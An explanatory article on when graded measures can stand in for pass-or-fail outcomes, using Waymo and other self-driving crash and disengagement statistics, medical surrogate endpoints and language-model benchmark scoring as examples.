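# Graded scores for pass-or-fail outcomes: self-driving car crashes and mathematics answers

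## What a graded score must do to stand in for a pass-or-fail outcome

A pass-or-fail outcome has only two possible values on each occasion. A car either crashes or does not, and an answer to a mathematics question is either right or wrong. A crash record therefore does not distinguish a car that stops 10 cm short of a pedestrian from one that never came within 50 metres of anyone, and a sum that is off by one digit is as wrong as a blank page. A graded measure, such as the gap between bumper and pedestrian or the share of correct digits, is a score that can take many values on a single occasion, so it can record a narrow escape or a partial success.

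Two groups of engineers badly want a graded score that changes before the pass-or-fail outcome does. Developers of automated driving systems, which steer and brake without a human driver, need to know whether this year's software is safer than last year's. Lin, Guo and colleagues point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that severe crashes are so rare that answering this statistically takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, test their models on mathematics, where a model that is close to solving a set of hard questions but still fails them all gets the same zero as a much weaker model.

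The score on one occasion is easily confused with the outcome rate. The score describes a single result, such as stopping with 10 cm to spare or getting four of an answer's five digits right. The outcome rate is the share or frequency of pass-or-fail outcomes over many occasions, such as crashes per million miles or the percentage of answers correct. This rate is already a continuous number, so the complaint that "crash or no crash" is too coarse applies only to a single trip. The problem with the rate is that it takes many trips to estimate precisely.

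Nobody observes the underlying ability directly. In its 2018 report on automated driving, the American research organisation RAND defined a vehicle's safety as its overall ability to operate without harm to passengers or other road users, and placed that ability on a continuum. The outcome rate depends on both the ability and the situations in which the system is used. A mediocre driving system on empty roads can have fewer crashes per mile than a good one in a city centre, and a weak model does well on easy sums. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any inference from observations to ability as an assumption that needs to be validated.

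### The hurdle and the link function

In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a system learning a task to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short stretch.

For example, suppose the heights of the athlete's jumps are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve) around their average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance of clearing the 100 cm hurdle is then Φ((m − 100) / 5), where m is the average height in centimetres and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

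| Average jump height | Chance of clearing 1 m | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 2% | |
| 95 cm | 16% | 14 points |
| 100 cm | 50% | 34 points |
| 105 cm | 84% | 34 points |
| 110 cm | 98% | 14 points |

The average rises by the same 5 cm in every row, so a coach who measured the jumps would have seen steady progress. If the coach had counted only cleared hurdles, there would have seemed to be almost no progress while the average rose from 80 to 90 cm, then a sudden breakthrough, then a plateau.

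The link function is the rule that converts a value of the graded measure into a probability of the outcome. In the table, that value is the athlete's average height. For a single finished jump, the function is a step, since 99 cm always fails and 101 cm always clears. Jumps scatter around the average, which smooths the step into an S-shaped curve. Less scatter makes the curve steeper. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, for example, the probability of clearing the bar rises from under 1% at an average of 95 cm to over 99% at 105 cm.

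*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the general case. A model of scale s has a continuous score Z, and the benchmark reports only the probability that Z exceeds the task's threshold τ. The score may rise slowly, for instance with the logarithm of scale, while the reported probability rises sharply. Traffic researchers use the same kind of threshold. Campbell (2008), in *Collision Surrogates*, described a method that tracks a measure of how close two road users come to colliding. The encounter counts as a conflict if the measure falls below a chosen value, and as a collision if it falls below zero.

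Link functions are also steep for tasks with many steps, because every step must succeed. If a solution needs ten steps, each of which succeeds independently 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Barak worries that for many real tasks we don't know how to break the whole into predictable steps, especially before anyone has solved the task, which leaves us without a graded score to track. His post is part of a dispute over emergent abilities, which appear absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. The choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), not all of them.

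### Four tests

A graded measure tracks an outcome when changes in the measure reliably predict changes in the outcome rate, including for systems it was not fitted on. To do this, it must meet four conditions. It must rank systems in the same order as the outcome does. The function that links the score to the outcome rate must be known. People must be able to measure the score before there are many outcomes to count. Finally, the link must hold for new systems and keep holding when people try to improve the score.

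A graded score should at least rank athletes by how often they clear the hurdle, and average jump height can fail to do this. An athlete who averages 94 cm with the usual scatter of 5 cm clears it 12% of the time, while a more erratic athlete who averages 92 cm with a scatter of 10 cm clears it 21% of the time. Ranking by average height puts the first athlete ahead even though the second succeeds more often. Success at this stage comes from unusually good jumps, and the average gives little information about those. Crashes likewise come from unusually bad moments of driving.

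A graded score can rank cases correctly without showing how much an improvement changes the chance of passing. An extra five centimetres adds 14 percentage points at one place in the table and 34 at another, and someone who knows only that higher is better cannot tell which gain to expect. In driving, how to convert close encounters into collisions was still unsettled when Campbell listed the open questions. He marked the simplest candidate, in which collisions equal a constant times the number of close encounters, "probably too simple".

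A graded score is meant to give a result earlier than the pass-or-fail outcome would. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that near-crashes happen roughly 10 to 15 times as often as crashes, so a count of near-crashes reaches any given size in about a tenth to a fifteenth of the mileage. Getting results early matters for a new kind of vehicle. RAND warned that waiting for enough miles before commercial deployment would almost certainly mean going without the possible benefits for a very long time.

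For a graded score to warn of a jump in a language model's abilities, researchers have to identify the score before the jump happens. A score found afterwards may still explain the jump. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics for supposedly sudden abilities only after others had found the jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of hindsight bias, in which people recognise the right smooth metric only after the ability has shown up on the metric they cared about.

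The last and hardest test is whether the score still tracks the outcome once people are rewarded for improving it. Suppose the coach measures jump height at the crown of the head. Higher readings go with cleared hurdles as long as athletes jump in their usual style. Once the coach pays by the centimetre, an athlete can gain several by straightening up in mid-air, with feet no higher than before, and hit the bar. Similarly, if the developer of a driving system has to report every episode of hard braking, one way to improve the figures is to make the car brake more gently, even when only hard braking would prevent a collision. Both measures can be manipulated. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), RAND's framework calls for methods of measuring safety that are valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable".

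### Prentice's criterion

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than either driving or machine learning. Trials that wait for deaths are slow and large, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they can measure sooner. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know a patient's surrogate readings up to a given time, learning which treatment the patient received must not change our estimate of the risk of the true endpoint. In symbols, λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S), where λ is the rate of the true endpoint at time t, S is the history of the surrogate and x is the treatment. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the risk.

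Treated and untreated patients must share one link function between the surrogate and the outcome. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, plotted outcome against surrogate with a line for each group of a trial. A better surrogate means a better outcome when the two lines coincide, but when they differ, even a perfect correlation within each group can lead to the wrong conclusion about the treatment.

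One of their examples concerns adenomas, benign growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. To use invented numbers, suppose 20% of untreated patients have adenomas and 5% of those develop cancer, which is 1% of the whole group. A drug reduces the share with adenomas to 15%, but 10% of those patients develop cancer, which is 1.5% of the whole group. The surrogate, adenomas, has improved by a quarter, but the outcome, cancer, has become worse by half. Similarly, a new driving system can have fewer near misses than the old one but more crashes if it escapes from a smaller share of them.

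Improving a score can make the outcome worse, as happened with drugs given to heart attack patients. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Fleming and DeMets recount in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that doctors gave drugs that suppress these beats to more than 200,000 people a year in the United States before any trial had tested whether the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). In the final analysis of two of the drugs, as summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

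Extra heartbeats would have ranked patients well and could have been measured early. They failed as a surrogate because their link to the outcome held among untreated patients but not among patients given a drug. Fleming and DeMets think the most likely cause of such failures is that the treatment also affects the outcome in unforeseen ways that bypass the surrogate.

Under Prentice's condition, a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice noted that blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming add, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), that a surrogate valid for one drug may not be valid even for another of the same class. By analogy, a measure that predicted crashes for one generation of driving software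 needs to be checked again for the next.

The condition is also hard to verify, as Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) observe. Checking it empirically requires a body of true outcomes, but people use surrogates because true outcomes are scarce.

### Forecasting, safety assurance and training

How strictly these requirements apply depends on what the measure is for. A forecaster wants to know the outcome rate of a system that does not exist yet or that nobody has tested enough. The forecaster needs to know the link function, and it must also hold for the next system, but a moderate error is tolerable. A measure that correlates with the outcome without any causal connection to it may be enough, provided that nobody is trying to raise it.

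Safety assurance requires more than ranking cars from better to worse. Someone has to decide whether a car may drive among people who never agreed to the risk, and even the best-ranked car may not be safe enough. Lin and colleagues observe that the developer or operator often holds the fullest data on mileage and failures and may have a stake in the result. They think operators' studies can still be valid, but need open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

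Medical statisticians make a similar distinction between early and decisive trials, though they disagree about when a surrogate is acceptable. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in the small trials that decide whether a drug deserves a large one, but want the large trial to measure the true outcome unless someone has rigorously validated the surrogate. Baker and Kramer would not base conclusions on a mere correlate even in the small trials. The two positions are closer than they look, because if a surrogate made a bad drug look good, the large trial would reveal the mistake. But a misleading surrogate could still lead researchers to drop a good drug before it reached a large trial.

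In training, the developer feeds the score back into the system, which adjusts to raise it. The developer doesn't need to know the link function, as long as better attempts score higher than worse ones. Partial credit is valuable because a model that gets every answer wrong otherwise has nothing to learn from. But training tests a measure more severely than any other use, because it will find any way to raise the score without improving the outcome. A car rewarded only for the distance it keeps from the vehicle ahead can raise its score by braking hard whenever the gap shrinks, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

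## Crash counts: measuring the outcome itself

A crash count measures the outcome itself, so it needs no link function, and a car that brakes more gently but still hits someone does not get a better count. The drawback is that a fleet has to drive many miles before its count of severe crashes is informative, even if that count is zero.

### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of F per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To show with 95% confidence, the usual standard, that a fleet's rate is below F, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3, so the required distance is about 3/F miles.

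*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the minimum, for a fleet that never kills anyone. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, a researcher has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion. The distances shrink for more frequent events, as Kalra and Paddock showed:

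| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

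*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters a lot for large improvements. For a car that is 90% safer than a human driver, the formula behind the 11 billion gives just 70 million miles, although even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The objection matters little for a 20% improvement, where researchers would expect dozens of deaths, and it doesn't affect the 275 million, which is calculated without the bell curve. The blog Driverless Future makes a smaller correction, arguing that the human figure should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. On the blog's numbers, that lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the 275 million to about 300 million.

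Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Ten years later, one fleet has driven far enough to test both points.

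### Waymo's record and its margin of error

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver ("rider-only" miles) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of the rates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

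| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's count | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | about 13 | about 286 | 95% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

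The last row is based on three crashes, so chance could have changed it a lot. The usual margin of error, 1.96 times the square root of the count, gives 3 ± 3.4, a range that includes negative numbers of crashes. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, avoids this. If μ is the expected number of serious crashes over this distance, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

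The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of μ at which three crashes or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025 gives μ = 8.8. The lower end, at which three crashes or more would have a 2.5% chance, is 0.62. Dividing both by 271.3 gives 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Compared with 58 expected crashes, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the published rate to three times it, and even the highest rate in that range is far below the human benchmark.

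In March 2026, after 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or 35 fewer. In June, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94%, or 47 fewer. Both pairs of numbers imply three serious crashes, the same number as in the latest edition. The reduction rose from 92% in March to 95% in the latest edition because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to the count. Late police reports may explain some of that rise, because Waymo requests the report for each crash that may belong in this category and lists the case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

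Waymo includes deaths in the serious category but does not compare them separately, because its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's mileage.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes involving highly automated vehicles in federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off (Tucson.com, *Data*). A comparison that ignores fault has to include this crash. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor comparison for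 city taxis because it includes freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall.

### The human benchmark

Waymo's crashes are easier to count than human drivers' crashes. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and until June 2025 that included almost any physical contact. Human drivers report far less. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

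It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so the crash total should include both cars. The United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure corresponds to the risk of a single car. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make its crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers as it is.

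NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo anticipates the missing reports by multiplying the human injury rate by 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. This correction favours Waymo, and the national estimate may not fit these five cities. Even without it, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

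The last step adjusts for location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in its Phoenix benchmark, and rates also differ between neighbourhoods. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate of each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. The benchmark changes as the service area changes, and an earlier edition gave 7.91 for San Francisco. The percentage reduction can therefore change because the human benchmark has changed.

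Some differences remain. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of its five cities gets much snow. The confidence intervals allow only for chance, so they don't cover errors of this kind. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold for the whole advantage in injury crashes to vanish.

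### Outside checks and objections

Waymo chose the method for its own comparison, supplies the mileage and sorts the crashes into categories. But the method has been peer reviewed, the crash reports are in a federal database, and anyone can download the files and repeat the calculation.

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that studies crashes. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024. After combining repeated reports of the same incident, they had 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the description of each of these crashes rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes to the police if the cars had carried no expensive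 sensors or company name.

Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's own study of its first 56.7 million miles had found a 79% reduction, and the company told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that the new research confirmed this. The two studies handle under-reporting in opposite ways but get nearly the same result, which is good evidence that neither correction produced the reduction. The check is only partly independent, though, because the mileage came from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash descriptions.

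The estimates for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, the IIHS researchers found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo now claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures cover different outcomes and years. The institute also took its human crash rate from the whole urban area, without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives, and crash rates tend to be higher in the dense parts of a city. In Austin, where Waymo had barely started, its crash rate was 4% above the human rate, but the sample was very small.

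Most critics accept the crash counts but question the comparison with human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury, so empty seats cannot explain much of the result.

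A more serious objection is that the comparison uses the average driver, who may be drunk, tired or driving an old car. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. CleanTechnica's admiring *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* also suggests that a comparison with cars of the same age that have modern driver assistance would be better.

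Waymo's partial answer is that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are only about a quarter of all crashes, so emergency braking alone would prevent roughly an eighth of the total. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The newer vehicles had fewer claims than average, but still far more than Waymo's.

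Waymo has separately compared how well its cars avoid collisions with how well an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger does. It has no such benchmark for crash rates, because data on how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive are not readily available. Waymo says its comparison with the average driver instead measures how its cars change the present level of safety. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would be safer riding in one than driving.

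According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. For example, a car that blocks a junction adds nothing to an injury rate. No rate exists for any other company, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven.

### Can minor crashes stand in for severe ones?

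Bishop's shortcut would work if crashes of every severity fell by the same proportion, because a developer could then estimate the death rate from minor crashes. The simplest version assumes a constant ratio of serious to minor crashes, which can be tested with Waymo's figures. The human benchmark has 58 serious crashes and 1,024 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have come with about 10 serious ones. The same method predicts about 11 from its 80 airbag crashes. The actual number is three, and the upper limit of the confidence interval calculated above is 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless several police reports are still outstanding.

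The forecast had the right direction and was too pessimistic by a factor of about three. The kinds of crash explain why. Waymo breaks its figures down by type, and the reductions are very uneven:

| Crash type | Airbag crashes: expected | Waymo | Injury crashes: expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 169 | 88 |
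| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | | |
| With a pedestrian | | | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | | | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's cars have 95% fewer airbag crashes at intersections than human drivers do, but only 41% fewer front-to-rear ones. A driver can avoid running into the car ahead, but has much less control over the car behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that others ran into them 40% less often. As a result, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A count dominated by other people's mistakes measures the software imprecisely, and it provides little information about the violent collisions that the software mostly avoids.

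The error could just as easily have gone the other way. A fleet might eliminate minor crashes but keep a rare, deadly fault, and its total would still look excellent. Head-on crashes are a reason for caution. Waymo had nine with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Teoh and colleagues judged head-on crashes the type most likely to merit a police report. They also recall a case that no count of minor crashes would have predicted, in which a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path.

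Sorting crashes into injury, airbag and serious gives only a few levels of severity. Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, is a continuous measure of severity and one of the best predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. If two vehicles lock together on impact, the first one's delta-V is the closing speed multiplied by m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is its own mass and m₂ is the other's. A stationary car struck from behind at 20 miles per hour by a car of equal weight gains 10 miles per hour. If a truck three times as heavy strikes it at the same speed, it gains 15.

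Waymo uses its cars' sensors to estimate delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision. In 41% of its reported collisions, delta-V was less than 1 mile per hour for both vehicles. These collisions usually leave a dent or a scratch, so a raw total of "crashes" means little. The 41% figure can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers, because people seldom report such light collisions and no reliable human figure exists.

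It also doesn't work well for comparing Waymo with itself over time. If the cars avoided every trivial contact and nothing else changed, the share of trivial collisions would fall from 41% to zero and the average delta-V would rise, even though the roads had become safer. The share has already fallen from 45% in an earlier edition from Waymo, but that may have nothing to do with driving, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025.

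Delta-V also fails as a measure of harm to pedestrians. A two-tonne car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 miles per hour slows by only about 1 mile per hour, so Waymo leaves such crashes out of the figure. Delta-V can grade the harm in recorded crashes, but it provides no information from the millions of miles driven without a crash.

### New software and new cities

Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software and vehicles. Its main figures pool all of them because smaller portions would contain too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is common in vehicle safety research, and recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. But the pooled rate is an average of past versions, so it may differ from the rate for the version passengers ride in now.

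Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. To show from crashes alone, with 95% confidence, that a new release has serious crashes less often than human drivers, Waymo would need 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash. That is less than a month of driving. Showing that the release is no worse than its predecessors is much harder. They had a serious crash about every 90 million miles, so the release would need some 270 million miles without one. That would take well over a year at the present pace, and Waymo would have replaced the release long before then. Kalra and Paddock had also noticed that the cars' performance becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

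New places raise the problem that Thomas pointed out. For Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026, the company lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time. More frequent outcomes provide better evidence. Injury crashes in Atlanta are already 87% below the benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions. That consistency makes a good result in the next city more likely if the city resembles the first five.

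Moving to freeways or snow is a bigger change. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but Waymo's comparison excludes them. *Data* reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. No amount of city driving data could have shown whether the cars were ready for freeway construction sites.

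Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by testing each version against acceptance criteria, not by its crash record. It uses the crashes afterwards to check those tests. Before a version carries passengers, evidence that it is safe has to come from events that are more frequent than crashes, such as near misses or takeovers by a human at the wheel.

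## Disengagements: counting the times a human takes over

Before developers let a car drive alone, they put a test driver behind the wheel to step in when something goes wrong. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or when the system detects a problem and hands over control. The usual score is miles per disengagement, the distance driven divided by the number of takeovers. Like a crash, a takeover either happens or does not, but takeovers are common enough to count after thousands of miles, rather than the millions needed for crashes.

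### California's league table

In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test automated cars on public roads to report disengagements. The version in force in 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements in which the technology failed or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required a takeover. Once a year, each company had to list where every disengagement happened, what caused it and who initiated it, along with the miles each car had driven.

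Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures selective, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The DMV discouraged such rankings. In California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, the department stated that it did not intend the reports for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. People compared them anyway. The campaign group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) used these figures for 2025 to argue that Nuro was not ready to carry passengers:

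| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Disengagement reports cover only testing, so they leave out Waymo's commercial robotaxi service and its low crash rates. Judged by these reports alone, Zoox appears to be three times as good as Waymo.

### Why the count need not follow crashes

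Suppose a car makes λ dangerous errors per mile, each of which would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The test driver catches a share p of these errors, and also takes over f times per mile when no crash would have followed. Leaving aside crashes that nobody in the car could prevent:

- disengagements per mile = pλ + f
- crashes per mile with a test driver = (1 − p)λ
- crashes per mile without one = λ

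The public wants to know λ, but the company reports only the sum pλ + f. The following invented figures, for 100,000 miles of testing, show how badly the sum can mislead:

| Car and test drivers | Dangerous errors | Errors caught | Unnecessary takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, cautious drivers | 2 | 2 | 18 | 5,000 |
| Car B, relaxed drivers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12,500 |
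| Car B, inattentive drivers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14,286 |

Car B makes twice as many dangerous errors as car A but has a much better score, because its drivers seldom take over as a precaution. In the last row, a driver misses an error and the car crashes, but the score still improves unless the company also counts the takeover after the crash. A company could raise its score by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

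To judge whether a takeover was necessary, companies simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted. For its first report to California, published in 2015, Google simulated 69 takeovers that its drivers had made for safety. It concluded that 13 of them had prevented the car from touching something, in two cases a traffic cone. Such results depend on the company's own assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

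Companies also judged for themselves whether safety had "required" a takeover, so two companies whose drivers took over equally often could report different totals.

Companies also choose where to test. A car might need a takeover every 50,000 miles in the suburbs and every 5,000 miles in the city. With the same software, it would average about 17,900 miles per disengagement if it did 80% of its driving in the suburbs, but only about 6,100 if it did 80% in the city.

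Something like this may have happened to Waymo. Its rate rose from 0.033 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2020 to 0.126 in 2021, according to the technology site techyes. Waymo attributed the rise to the introduction of a new vehicle. An analyst quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* thought the cause was Waymo moving much more of its testing to San Francisco. Under either explanation, the rate could have nearly quadrupled without the software getting worse.

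### Remote assistance

Once a company removes the test driver, it can no longer count that driver's takeovers. The obvious substitute is to count how often the car gets help from remote assistants, employees who can view its camera feeds and answer questions such as whether a lane is closed. They usually advise the car instead of steering it.

Requests for help show how often a car detects that it is stuck or unsure, and how many staff a fleet needs. But a car that has not detected a pedestrian will not request help to avoid them, whereas an alert test driver would see the pedestrian and brake. An overconfident system can therefore make fewer requests than a cautious one and still be more dangerous. Remote assistants are also unlikely to prevent a crash that is a second away, so records of their interventions cannot replace records of test drivers' interventions in emergencies.

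### Cruise's score and the October 2023 collision

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had an excellent disengagement record. It averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, and its 2022 report to the DMV listed nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or one per 95,901. *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica, reports that eight of the nine were to prevent accidents caused by other drivers. With only nine events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement, but even the lower end was a good score for the time.

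On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that, after the collision, Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology.

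One collision is too little evidence to estimate a crash rate. According to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024), Cruise had driven up to 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, with a 65% chance of at least one. This comparison is rough because the benchmark covers the places where Waymo drives. Still, the collision alone doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Nor does it rule out that companies with better disengagement scores generally have fewer crashes.

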